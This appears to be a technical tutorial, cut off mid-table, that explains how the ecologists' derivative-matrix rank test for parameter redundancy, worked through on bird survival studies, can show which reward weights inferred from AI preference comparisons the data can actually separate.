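# Using the derivative-matrix rank test to find reward weights that AI behaviour cannot separate

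## The problem of inseparable weights, and the ideas needed to test for it

A reward function gives a number to each thing an agent might do or bring about, with higher numbers for what the agent favours. Nobody can read this function directly from most AI systems, so researchers record a system's choices and look for the numbers that best predict them. The usual simple form is a weighted sum of named features, and the coefficients are the reward weights. Sometimes two weights affect every recorded choice in the same way, so researchers cannot tell from the choices how much of the effect belongs to each. Ecologists have long had the same problem when estimating the survival rates of wild birds, and their test for it can also be applied to reward weights.

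Take an AI system that chooses between two drafts of an answer. An analyst scores each draft on accuracy, length and detail, and supposes that its reward is

$$r = w_A \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_L \cdot \text{length} + w_D \cdot \text{detail}.$$

In every recorded choice, the longer draft is also the more detailed one, by the same number of points. When the difference is two points, length and detail together add $2w_L + 2w_D$ to that draft's lead, so only the sum $w_L + w_D$ affects the predictions. If the estimated sum is 1, weights of 0.8 on length and 0.2 on detail fit exactly as well as 0.2 and 0.8, or 1.5 and −0.5. Another thousand such choices would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help the analyst determine how it is split between the two weights.

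This would be harmless if people used the weights only to predict more choices of that sort, but someone who reads "length 0.8, detail 0.2" in a table will conclude that the system favours long answers and gives little weight to detail. Suppose the system must choose between a padded draft and a compact one that is equally accurate, one point shorter and one point more detailed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard choice rule defined below, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 give the padded draft a 65% chance of winning. The weights 0.2 and 0.8 give it 35%, and 1.5 and −0.5 give it 88%. The recorded choices give no reason to prefer any one of these forecasts.

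Researchers infer preferences in large part to forecast unfamiliar choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a summary of past behaviour can support some predictions, but predicting the effects of changes with no close precedent requires knowing the preferences behind that behaviour. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, similarly warn that in biology a parameter that makes no difference in the training data may become critical when the model has to predict something else.

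Length and informativeness go together in practice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest association with the ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. The same people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so the 5.56 points may reflect a preference for length itself or for the information that longer answers tend to carry. The regression included a count of numbers and capitalised words as a measure of information, but that count barely correlated with how informative people found an answer.

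Changing a single weight can also have unintended effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score well on a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither of these problems. Length and confidence are correlated here but not exactly inseparable, and the paper's theory assumes that no feature duplicates another. Exact inseparability is the limiting case, in which the data cannot show which feature to penalise.

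### Statistical terms

A *parameter* is an unknown number in a model, such as $w_L$, that the analyst estimates from data. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, as a function of the parameters. Suppose a certain weight on length implies that the system picks the longer draft 70% of the time, and we observe it pick the longer draft twice and then the shorter one. The likelihood of that weight is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the parameter values that make the likelihood as large as possible. When weights are inseparable, the likelihood has a flat ridge of equally good values instead of a single peak, and the software stops somewhere along it.

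A model is *identifiable* if different parameter values always give different probabilities for the data. It is *globally* identifiable if this holds across all permitted values, and *locally* identifiable if it holds among values close to one another. Preston and colleagues illustrate the difference with a curve that is the sum of two decaying terms, $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$. Decay rates of 1 and 3 produce the same curve as 3 and 1, so the model is not globally identifiable. It is still locally identifiable, because no other pair of rates near 1 and 3 gives that curve. Requiring the first rate to be the larger removes the ambiguity.

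*Parameter redundancy* is more serious. A model is parameter redundant if it can be rewritten with fewer parameters, as when the single number $w_L + w_D$ replaces two weights. The values that fit equally well then form a continuous line, so local identifiability fails too. Gimenez, Viallefont and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for investigating parameter redundancy*, show how easily this misleads, using data on 294 dippers, small river birds that observers marked and looked for again over seven years. In the standard model, the last year's survival probability and the last year's probability of resighting a live bird appear only as a product. Two software packages both estimated each probability as 0.728, but 0.59 and 0.9 fit just as well because their product is also 0.53. A biologist who trusted the survival estimate might look for the cause of a decline in survival that had not happened.

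Counting a model's parameters does not show whether it is redundant. Gimenez and colleagues cite a model of birds ringed at birth that is redundant but stops being so when the analyst adds parameters by letting first-year survival vary over time. One can spot a product or a sum by eye in small models, but larger ones need a formal test, which relies on two ideas from linear algebra.

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its rows that carry independent information. A matrix with the rows (1, 2), (3, 1) and (6, 2) has rank 2, because the last row is twice the middle one. A *null vector* lists multipliers, not all zero, that make the rows cancel. For this matrix, (0, 2, −1) is a null vector, because twice the middle row minus the last row leaves only zeros. In the test, each row records how the predictions respond to one parameter, so a null vector gives a way to change the parameters without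 changing the predictions, at least for small changes. For length and detail, this means adding to one weight whatever is subtracted from the other.

### Terms for rewards and behaviour

Choosing between drafts takes one step, but many systems act over many steps. The standard model for these is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving to each next state after an action, a *reward function* that scores each action in each state, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For a help-desk assistant, the state could be the conversation so far, and the actions could be to answer now or to ask a clarifying question. The reward function might give 10 for solving the problem and −1 for each extra question. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now.

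A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest long-run value, and real behaviour is rarely so consistent. A *soft-optimal agent* takes better actions more often, with probabilities

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.25 and about 52% at 10. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that two research traditions arrived at this rule separately. Economists suppose that the agent responds to small random payoffs the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers suppose that it receives a bonus for varying its actions. When their scales match, the two accounts predict identical behaviour, so no record of choices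 could distinguish them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Even unlimited data would not fully determine the reward function. Kang sets out the classical result that many reward functions produce exactly the same soft-optimal behaviour, because a reward added when the agent reaches a state can be subtracted later (potential shaping).

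The *Bradley-Terry model* covers comparisons of two items. It sets the log-odds of preferring A to B, that is, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, equal to the difference in reward:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B.$$

When an AI makes a single choice between options A and B under the soft-optimal rule at temperature 1, its chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 for A and 2 for B give a 73% chance of choosing A, and so do rewards of 103 and 102.

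### Three questions that people confuse

An analyst who says that two weights "cannot be estimated" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes the model itself makes two weights inseparable. Suppose the analyst computes the detail score from the word count. Length and detail are then the same feature in every possible pair of drafts, so no data can separate their weights. Cole (2017), in *Identifiability*, calls this intrinsic parameter redundancy. To separate the weights, the analyst has to change the model or the features.

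*Can this data set separate them?* Suppose independent readers score detail, but the data include no comparison of a compact, detailed draft with a padded one. The redundancy is then extrinsic, because it comes from a gap in the data rather than a flaw in the model. Gimenez and colleagues describe a similar case in bird studies. If observers see no birds in one year, they can estimate survival across the whole interval around that year, but not survival into it and out of it separately. A bigger sample with the same gap would not help, but a modest number of well-chosen pairs might.

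Weights that pass the rank test may still be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose that 10 choices out of 1,000 set a padded draft against an equally accurate compact one, as in the example above. The weights are now separable, but only those ten choices carry information about the difference $w_L - w_D$. If the true difference is 0.6, the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is about 0.66. Even an analyst whose estimate was exactly right could not rule out −0.6, which would reverse the ranking of the two features. Cole calls a model near-redundant when it passes the test but behaves like one that fails. More data with the same mixture of choices does help here.

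The ratings data that Chen and colleagues used show the precision problem in practice. People showed stable differences in how much weight they gave to length, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, and the estimates of individual weights were poor. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole group.

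### Whose choices the data record

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models pick one of two tasks and then carry it out. To find out which kinds of question the models favour, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model with 15 features, divided into 48 levels, and read the coefficients as preferences. They found a strong aversion to questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. They left out features that overlapped strongly with others, and they caution that something merely correlated with their labels could be driving the results. Their fitting method also penalises large coefficients. Such a penalty gives a single set of coefficients even when infinitely many sets fit the choices equally well (if the choices determined only the sum of the weights on length and detail, it would split that sum evenly), so a complete table of coefficients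 is not evidence that the choices determined them.

Analysts sometimes construct the "choice" themselves. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a language model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model. They treated the trained model's answer as the preferred one, although neither model chose between the two. Because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, they estimated a distribution of weights and argued that methods returning a single estimate are overconfident.

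Other data sets record human judgements. People compare or rate answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then they train the AI system to score well on the reward model. Weights fitted to such data describe the raters and are at most indirect evidence about the AI system, which may have learned something else from the training. The mathematics of separability is the same for both kinds of data, and collecting more judgements does not make inseparable weights separable. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size.

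The rank test assumes that an AI system's choices express stable preferences, which may not be true. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests for stable preferences before estimating how averse each model is to risk.

### The order of work

Separability should be checked before the model is fitted. Cole shows why with a census of lapwings, in which the number of young per adult and the survival rate of those young enter the model only as a product. One starting point for the search led to a survival rate of 0.51 and 1.64 young per adult, and another led to 0.27 and 3.16. Both gave the same likelihood and, up to rounding, the same product. The standard errors did signal a problem. The first run gave a standard error of about 45 for the survival rate, which cannot exceed 1, and the second gave none for either number. But this warning comes only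 after fitting and is not dependable. Cole notes that software sometimes reports definite but incorrect standard errors for a model with inseparable parameters. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists fitting before checking as a common mistake, along with blaming the software for a property of the model and the measurements.

A tester therefore proceeds as follows.

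1. Write down the features, the weights and the choice rule, and note which quantities, such as the temperature or the discount factor, count as known.
2. Find out whether the model could separate the weights given every choice of the relevant kind. This is the rank test: list what the data determine, differentiate it with respect to the parameters, and compare the rank of the resulting matrix with the number of parameters.
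3. Repeat the test with only the choices in the actual data set.
4. If the rank falls short, use the null vectors to work out which weights, or which combinations of them, the data can still determine. Then decide whether to change the model or collect different choices.
5. Fit the model, and check how precisely the data determine each weight or combination.
6. Interpret only what passed. After any change to the features, the choice rule or the data, go back to step 1.

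## How ecologists run the test, step by step

The rank test grew out of work in economics. In 1971 the econometrician Thomas Rothenberg published a general condition for identifiability that uses the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. Before that, researchers had mostly examined models one at a time (Hubbard, 2014, *Parameter Redundancy with Applications in Statistical Ecology*). Statisticians who study animal survival later found a simpler matrix to check. *Detecting parameter redundancy* (Catchpole and Morgan, 1997) proved that for a wide class of models the rank of a matrix of first derivatives determines whether the model is redundant. *Estimation in parameter-redundant models* (Catchpole, Morgan and Freeman, 1998) then showed how to find the combinations of parameters that the data can still determine. In 2010 Diana Cole and two co-authors extended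 the method to models outside that class.

### A study with three visits

Suppose observers visit a bird colony three times, a year apart. On the first visit they mark some birds and release them. On the second they note which marked birds they see, mark some new ones and release them all. On the third they only note which marked birds they see. The Cormack-Jolly-Seber model, the standard one for such data, has four parameters here. Two are the probabilities that a bird survives from the first visit to the second ($\phi_1$) and from the second to the third ($\phi_2$). The other two, $p_2$ and $p_3$, are the probabilities that observers see a living marked bird on the second and third visits.

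The tester first needs an exhaustive summary, which is a list of quantities that together determine everything the model implies about the data. Cole and McCrea (2016), in *Parameter redundancy in discrete state-space and integrated models*, define it as a vector $\kappa(\theta)$ that takes the same value at two parameter settings exactly when the model is the same at both. For this study the list has three entries, one for each way observers can see a bird again.

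| Released on | Next seen on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | Visit 2 | $\phi_1 p_2$ |
| Visit 1 | Visit 3 | $\phi_1(1-p_2)\phi_2 p_3$ |
| Visit 2 | Visit 3 | $\phi_2 p_3$ |

The middle entry describes a bird that survived the first year, was missed on the second visit, survived another year and was then seen. The probability that a bird never reappears is 1 minus the other probabilities for birds released on the same visit, so it adds no information to a list that already contains them.

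A model has many exhaustive summaries. Cole and McCrea compare three for one model: nine terms of the log-likelihood, nine probabilities, and the three probabilities left after removing repeats and any that can be derived from the others. All three summaries give the same rank and the same null vectors, so Cole and McCrea recommend using the simplest.

It matters more that the list is complete. Earlier summaries for yearly population counts used only the expected counts, so they could not show whether the data determine the sizes of the random fluctuations. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, built a summary from the spectral density, which describes how strongly a series varies at each frequency. When they applied it to the redundant lapwing census model, the matrix had rank 4 for five parameters, and the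 sizes of both kinds of random error were estimable.

### The derivative matrix and its rank

Next the tester differentiates each entry of the summary with respect to each parameter:

$$D = \frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial \theta} = \begin{pmatrix} p_2 & (1-p_2)\phi_2 p_3 & 0 \\ 0 & \phi_1(1-p_2)p_3 & p_3 \\ \phi_1 & -\phi_1\phi_2 p_3 & 0 \\ 0 & \phi_1(1-p_2)\phi_2 & \phi_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows belong to $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in that order, and the columns follow the table. The zero at the top right, for example, is there because first-year survival has no effect on birds released on the second visit.

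The second and fourth rows are multiples of each other, since multiplying the second by $\phi_2$ and the fourth by $p_3$ both give $(0,\ \phi_1(1-p_2)\phi_2p_3,\ \phi_2p_3)$. The first, third and fourth rows form a square matrix with determinant $-\phi_1\phi_2^2p_3$, which is zero only if $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ or $p_3$ is zero. The rank is therefore 3. The model has four parameters, so its deficiency is $4 - 3 = 1$ and it is redundant.

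This rank is *symbolic* because the calculation treats the parameters as letters, so the result holds for all but special parameter values. Ecologists often take logarithms of the probabilities before differentiating. This divides each column of the matrix by the corresponding probability, which simplifies the entries without changing the rank.

### What the data can still determine

A null vector $\alpha$ satisfies $\alpha^{\top}D = 0$. Here there is one, up to scaling:

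$$\alpha = (0,\ \phi_2,\ 0,\ -p_3).$$

It describes a change that leaves all three probabilities the same to first order. If $\phi_2$ rises by 1% and $p_3$ falls by 1%, the predictions hardly change. The zeros in the first and third places mean that $\phi_1$ and $p_2$ are not involved in this trade-off. The likelihood has a flat ridge, but it runs at right angles to the axes for $\phi_1$ and $p_2$, so the data still give each of those two parameters a unique best estimate.

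The same reasoning applies to any function of the parameters. If a move along a null vector changes a function $f(\theta)$ but leaves the predictions alone, no data of this kind can pin $f$ down. **A function of the parameters is locally estimable only if its gradient is orthogonal to every null vector:**

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i} = 0 \quad \text{for every null vector } \alpha.$$

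This holds at ordinary parameter values, where the rank stays the same nearby. If the equation also holds at all nearby values, the condition is sufficient as well.

The survival probability $\phi_2$ fails because the sum is $\phi_2 \times 1$, which is not zero. The product $\phi_2p_3$ passes because $\phi_2 \times p_3 - p_3 \times \phi_2 = 0$. The criterion also applies to the reward weights on accuracy, length and detail in the earlier example, whose null vector is $(0, 1, -1)$. The sum $w_L + w_D$ has gradient $(0,1,1)$ and passes, but the difference $w_L - w_D$, which determined the choice between the padded and compact drafts, has gradient $(0,1,-1)$ and fails.

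To find all the estimable combinations, and not only check a guess, the tester reads the criterion as a differential equation for an unknown function $f$:

$$\phi_2\frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi_2} - p_3\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_3} = 0.$$

One way to solve the equation is to start at some parameter values and keep moving in the direction of the null vector. After moving for a "time" $t$, survival has become $\phi_2e^{t}$ and detection $p_3e^{-t}$. Their product has not changed, and neither have $\phi_1$ and $p_2$. Every solution is a function of $\phi_1$, $p_2$ and $\phi_2p_3$, so the data determine these three quantities. When the deficiency is more than 1, $f$ must satisfy one such equation for each independent null vector. The number of independent solutions always equals the rank.

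### A redundancy that is harder to see

Cole and McCrea give a small example in which the trade-off is less obvious than in a product like $\phi_2p_3$. Ringers marked 1,147 young lapwings in 1963, and people had reported 18 of them dead by the end of the three years in the example. Let $\phi_1$ be survival in the first year of life and $\phi_a$ yearly survival after that, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_a$ be the chances that somebody finds and reports a bird that has died at each age. The summary is

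$$(1-\phi_1)\lambda_1,\qquad \phi_1(1-\phi_a)\lambda_a,\qquad \phi_1\phi_a(1-\phi_a)\lambda_a.$$

No two parameters appear only as a product. The derivative matrix nevertheless has rank 3 for four parameters, and with the order $\phi_1, \phi_a, \lambda_1, \lambda_a$ its null vector is

$$\left(-\phi_1,\ 0,\ -\frac{\phi_1\lambda_1}{1-\phi_1},\ \lambda_a\right).$$

Only adult survival can be estimated on its own. The other three parameters can change together without changing the predicted recoveries, and solving the differential equation gives the two combinations of them that can be estimated, $(1-\phi_1)\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1\lambda_a$. For example, a first-year survival of 0.5 with both reporting rates at 0.03 predicts the same recoveries as a first-year survival of 0.6 with a first-year reporting rate of 0.0375 and an adult reporting rate of 0.025.

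### The dippers, and cells with no birds in them

The seven-year dipper study has six survival probabilities and six detection probabilities, hence 12 parameters. Its table of cells has 21 entries, because birds released in the first year could next turn up in any of six later years, those released in the second in any of five, and so on. Gimenez and colleagues found that the derivative matrix has rank 11. In its null vector, only the last survival probability and the last detection probability have entries other than zero, so the other ten parameters are individually estimable. (The curvature of the fitted likelihood, computed numerically, leads to the same count.)

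The parameter count also affects which model ecologists choose. They often compare models with the Akaike information criterion, a score that includes a penalty of 2 points for each parameter that can be estimated from the data. This model has 11 such parameters, so its penalty should be 22. An analyst who counts 12 adds 24 instead and may rank the models in the wrong order.

The calculation so far uses only the model, so the redundancy it finds is intrinsic. To look for extrinsic redundancy, Gimenez and colleagues delete the columns for empty cells and calculate the rank again. The data from the 294 dippers filled only 11 of the 21 cells, but the smaller matrix still has rank 11, so the empty cells add no further redundancy.

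Deleting empty cells can make the rank too low, however. Gimenez and colleagues justify the deletion by noting that an empty cell's probability enters the likelihood raised to the power zero, but that probability also enters through the chance that a bird never reappears. Suppose that in the three-visit study no bird missed on the second visit turned up on the third. Deleting that cell leaves $\phi_1p_2$ and $\phi_2p_3$, and the rank falls to 2, as if $\phi_1$ and $p_2$ had become inseparable. Yet if observers released many birds, the empty cell suggests that they missed few living ones on the second visit and that $p_2$ is close to 1. Restoring the probability of never reappearing to the list brings the rank back to 3. Cole and McCrea leave such terms out of their lapwing summary only after assuming that no count is zero. The dipper result holds with or without the deletion, since the model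 itself caps the rank at 11.

*Parameter Redundancy and the Existence* (2019), which deals with tables of counts, distinguishes sampling zeros, where observers could have recorded something but did not, from structural zeros, where the expected count is zero. If nobody released a cohort, all its cells are structural zeros, and the tester can safely drop them.

Morgan (2009), in *Workshop on Parameter Redundancy Part I*, poses a case of this kind. A study has four visits but releases birds on only the first two. There are six parameters and five cells:

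$$\phi_1p_2,\quad \phi_1(1-p_2)\phi_2p_3,\quad \phi_1(1-p_2)\phi_2(1-p_3)\phi_3p_4,\quad \phi_2p_3,\quad \phi_2(1-p_3)\phi_3p_4.$$

Dividing the second cell by the fourth gives $\phi_1(1-p_2)$, as does dividing the third by the fifth, so one cell is redundant and the rank is 4. Releasing birds on the third visit too would raise the rank to 5. Without those releases, $\phi_2$ and $p_3$ are inseparable, in addition to the pair at the end of the study that no releases could separate. An ecologist can find this out before marking any birds.

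### Extending a result to longer studies

A result for three visits does not automatically hold for seven or seventy. Catchpole and Morgan proved an *extension theorem* for this purpose. Suppose that a model with summary $\kappa_1$ and parameters $\theta_1$ has full rank, and that more data add entries $\kappa_2$ and parameters $\theta_2$. The old entries do not depend on the new parameters, so the enlarged matrix has a block of zeros:

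$$D = \begin{pmatrix} \partial\kappa_1/\partial\theta_1 & \partial\kappa_2/\partial\theta_1 \\ 0 & \partial\kappa_2/\partial\theta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both blocks on the diagonal have full rank, so does the whole matrix. The tester only has to examine the new block.

For a redundant model, the tester first rewrites the model in terms of its estimable parameter combinations. The three-visit model then has parameters $\phi_1$, $p_2$ and $\beta_2 = \phi_2p_3$, and has full rank. A fourth visit adds two parameters to this version, $p_3$ and $\beta_3 = \phi_3p_4$, and three cells, two of which are $\beta_3$ and $\beta_2\beta_3(1-p_3)/p_3$. These two cells are enough to give the new block, the derivatives of the new cells with respect to the new parameters, rank 2. The total rank is therefore $3 + 2 = 5$, while the original four-visit model has six parameters. Each further visit adds two to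 both the parameter count and the rank, so a study with $K$ visits has $2K - 2$ parameters and rank $2K - 3$. For seven visits, this gives the dipper result of 12 parameters and rank 11 without any computer algebra.

The theorem can also show that collecting data for longer will never make every parameter estimable. Cole considers a version of the lapwing census model where survival varies from year to year but productivity does not. With $T$ years of counts, the model has $2T + 1$ parameters but the derivative matrix has rank $2T$, so the rank is one too low however long the census runs.

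An analyst can also remove redundancy by adding assumptions. Morgan takes a four-visit study with six parameters and rank 5, and replaces the three separate survival probabilities with a curve that depends on a measured quantity, such as the birds' average weight in each year. The new model has five parameters and full rank. The data determine the first two survival probabilities, which fix the curve's two coefficients if the measured quantity differed between those years. The curve then gives the third survival probability. The data also determine the product of this probability and the last detection probability, so dividing the product by the survival probability gives the detection probability. The estimate of survival in the final year depends on the assumed curve, because the data do not determine it separately. A rank result applies only to the model tested, so an analyst who doubts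 the curve should also doubt the separate estimates of final-year survival and detection.

### What the rank establishes

Catchpole and Morgan's proofs cover the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal, the Poisson and the binomial, and therefore yes-or-no choices. A model in this family is redundant exactly when the rank of $D$ is below the number of parameters at every setting. $D$ also has the same rank as the Fisher information, which connects the test with Rothenberg's. Little, Heidenreich and Li (2010) set out these results together in *Parameter Identifiability and Redundancy* and note that the rank of $D$ is generally much easier to find than that of the Fisher information.

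A full rank establishes less than one might hope. It guarantees that no *nearby* parameter values give the same predictions. To rule out distant ones, the tester has to set the summary equal to known numbers, $\kappa(\theta) = k$, and see whether the equations have a single solution. For the three-visit model in its reduced form they do:

$$\phi_2p_3 = k_3,\qquad \phi_1 = k_1 + \frac{k_2}{k_3},\qquad p_2 = \frac{k_1}{\phi_1}.$$

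If the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.054 and 0.54, then $\phi_1$ must be 0.5 and $p_2$ must be 0.8. The reduced model is globally identifiable as long as $k_3$ and $\phi_1$ are not zero.

Other full-rank models do have a second solution. Morgan discusses a network in which a yes-or-no condition affects several yes-or-no signs. If observers see three signs but never the condition, the model has seven parameters: the probability $p$ of the condition, the probability $a_i$ of each sign when the condition is present, and the probability $b_i$ of each sign when it is absent. Its rank is 7, but swapping the labels "present" and "absent" (replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and exchanging each $a_i$ with $b_i$) leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The model is therefore locally but not globally identifiable, and a rank calculation cannot detect the swap.

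The network also shows that a full rank can fail at special values. Factorising its derivative matrix yields the determinant

$$-p^3(1-p)^3(a_1-b_1)^2(a_2-b_2)^2(a_3-b_3)^2.$$

This is zero when the condition is always or never present, and also when any one sign is equally common with and without it. At those values the rank drops below the symbolic rank of 7. The rank also drops in the three-visit bird model if $\phi_1 = 0$, because no bird survives to the second visit and the data contain no information about the chance of seeing one.

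Catchpole and Morgan call a model *essentially* full rank if the rank is full at every permitted parameter value and *conditionally* full rank if it is full only at some. They proved that an essentially full-rank model is locally identifiable everywhere. A conditionally full-rank model may not be locally identifiable where the rank drops, so the tester should find those values and check whether the true parameters could be among them. For survival probabilities, the rank often drops at 0 or 1, which are easy to rule out. If it drops where two probabilities are equal, that case is harder to rule out in advance.

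Little and colleagues call parameters *weakly* locally identifiable if, for some possible data set, the likelihood has at most one maximum in their neighbourhood. This is weaker than local identifiability, which compares the model's predictions for all possible data. For models in the exponential family, the two conditions are largely equivalent. In particular, if such a model is redundant, no data set can give it an isolated best fit in the interior of the parameter space. Little and colleagues applied these results to models of how cancers develop and found that the models had at least two more parameters than any data could support.

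They also warn that a drop in rank at a single point can be misleading. Their example is a likelihood proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i (x_i - \theta_i)^4)$. At its peak, where each $\theta_i$ equals the observed $x_i$, all the second derivatives are zero, so the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has rank 0 even though the peak is unique. This refutes a published claim that a deficient Hessian at the best fit always means inseparable parameters. The derivative matrix can mislead in a similar way. If a model's only prediction is $\theta^3$, the derivative at $\theta = 0$ is zero, yet no other value of $\theta$ gives the same prediction. Rothenberg's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the rank to be constant in a neighbourhood of the point. A deficiency that persists at many different parameter values is real, but one that appears at a single value needs further checking.

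### Larger models and current software

*Solving problems in parameter redundancy using computer algebra* (Catchpole, Morgan and Viallefont, 2002) made it routine to run the symbolic test by providing procedures for the algebra program Maple. By the end of 2014, Hubbard could list 17 kinds of ecological model that researchers had examined for redundancy, including models of fish deaths, of animals moving between sites, and of whether a species is present at a location. *Parameter Redundancy in Capture-Recapture-Recovery Models* (Hubbard, Cole and Morgan, 2014) covered whole families of models at once, for studies of any length, so an ecologist who uses one of those models can look up the result in a table.

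Maple can run out of memory on complicated models, but a change of variables can simplify the matrix. Suppose that the summary $\kappa$ depends on $\theta$ only through some intermediate quantities $s$, and that $\partial s/\partial\theta$ has rank equal to the number of those quantities. Cole and McCrea quote a theorem that $\partial\kappa/\partial s$ then has the same rank as $D$. In the lapwing ringing model, the quantities $(1-\phi_1)\lambda_1$, $\phi_1\lambda_a$ and $\phi_a$ meet these conditions. Using them reduces the matrix from four rows to three and simplifies its entries. Finding suitable quantities takes some ingenuity and may not be practical for very large models.

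Rémi Choquet and Diana Cole published a more automatic alternative in 2012. Their *hybrid method* computes the derivatives exactly, with algebra or automatic differentiation, then evaluates the matrix at five random parameter settings and takes the largest rank. It uses the largest because the rank can fall below its general value at special settings but can never exceed it. Two programs for animal survival data, M-SURGE and E-SURGE, include the method.

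For the three-visit study, take $\phi_1 = 0.5$, $\phi_2 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.8$ and $p_3 = 0.9$. The matrix becomes

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.108 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.09 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & -0.27 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.06 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is 1.5 times the fourth, the rank is 3, and the null vector is $(0, 0.6, 0, -0.9)$. The entries for $\phi_1$ and $p_2$ are zero, so those parameters are estimable, while $\phi_2$ and $p_3$ are not.

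The hybrid method does not supply the formula $\phi_2p_3$. The gradient of $0.9\phi_2 + 0.6p_3$ is also orthogonal to the null vector at this one setting, so a numerical check there cannot distinguish the product from that weighted sum. Distinguishing them requires comparing the null vector at different settings. This limitation disappears when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the choice rule is known and depends on the weights only through differences in reward, because the null vectors are then the same everywhere.

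Newer programs automate more of the work. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* demonstrates StructuralIdentifiability.jl, a free package for differential equation models. The package tests local and global identifiability and computes the estimable combinations itself. Its standard analysis treats the system's starting state as unknown and typical. A particular starting state, such as an epidemic in which nobody has yet recovered, can make parameters more or less identifiable than the program reports, so the analyst has to examine it separately. According to the tutorial, researchers still use such checks too rarely and inconsistently, partly because interpreting the results takes some mathematics.

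Ecologists still use the symbolic test to find out why a model is hard to fit. Barraquand and Gibaud, working in Maple 2024.1, applied it to several common population models that had been hard to fit to real or simulated data. Most were identifiable in theory unless part of the population was unobserved, which suggests that the difficulty usually comes from too little information in the data. In *Invariant Image Reparameterisation*, Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) note that analysts rarely combine symbolic methods with methods that measure how well a given data set can determine a model's parameters, and propose a single framework for both.

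## Running the test on preference comparisons

In the bird studies, each probability is a product of several parameters, so finding the rank takes some algebra. Preference comparisons are simpler. If a system's reward is a weighted sum of features and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the derivative matrix is a table of the feature differences between the two options in each comparison, multiplied by a constant.

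### The rank of the feature differences

Let $f(A)$ be the list of option A's feature scores, $w$ the weights, and $x_c = f(A) - f(B)$ the difference between the two options in comparison $c$. At temperature $\tau$, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\eta_c = b\,(w \cdot x_c), \qquad b = 1/\tau.$$

A large temperature factor $b$ means consistent choices.

The log-odds of all the comparisons form an exhaustive summary. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the choice probabilities, and each probability $p$ and its log-odds $\eta$ determine each other through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

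The derivative of $\eta_c$ with respect to the weight $w_k$ is $b$ times the difference on feature $k$. If $X$ is the table of differences, with a row for each comparison and a column for each feature, then

$$D = b\,X^{\top}.$$

Multiplying a matrix by a positive number does not change its rank, so **the derivative matrix has the same rank as the table of feature differences $X$**. With $d$ features, the comparisons can separate all the weights exactly when $X$ has rank $d$.

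The calculation uses no recorded choices or fitted model, so an analyst can run it on a list of planned comparisons. Repeating a comparison improves precision but cannot raise the rank, because it adds a copy of an existing row. The result also holds for other known choice curves, as long as the probability rises steadily with the difference in reward.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) proves a more general version that allows known linear constraints on the weights. It also shows that each comparison contributes $p(1-p)x_cx_c^{\top}$ to the Fisher information matrix. This matrix therefore has the same rank as $X$ whenever every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, though one-sided choices can make some of its curvature tiny. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives the matching formula for reward models that need not be linear,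 replacing feature differences with differences in the reward's gradient.

### Three features and four comparisons

In the earlier example, $w_1$ is the weight on accuracy, $w_2$ on length and $w_3$ on detail. The system makes four kinds of comparison, each many times.

| Accuracy | Length | Detail | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $b\,w_1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $b\,(w_2+w_3)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $b\,(w_1+w_2+w_3)$ |
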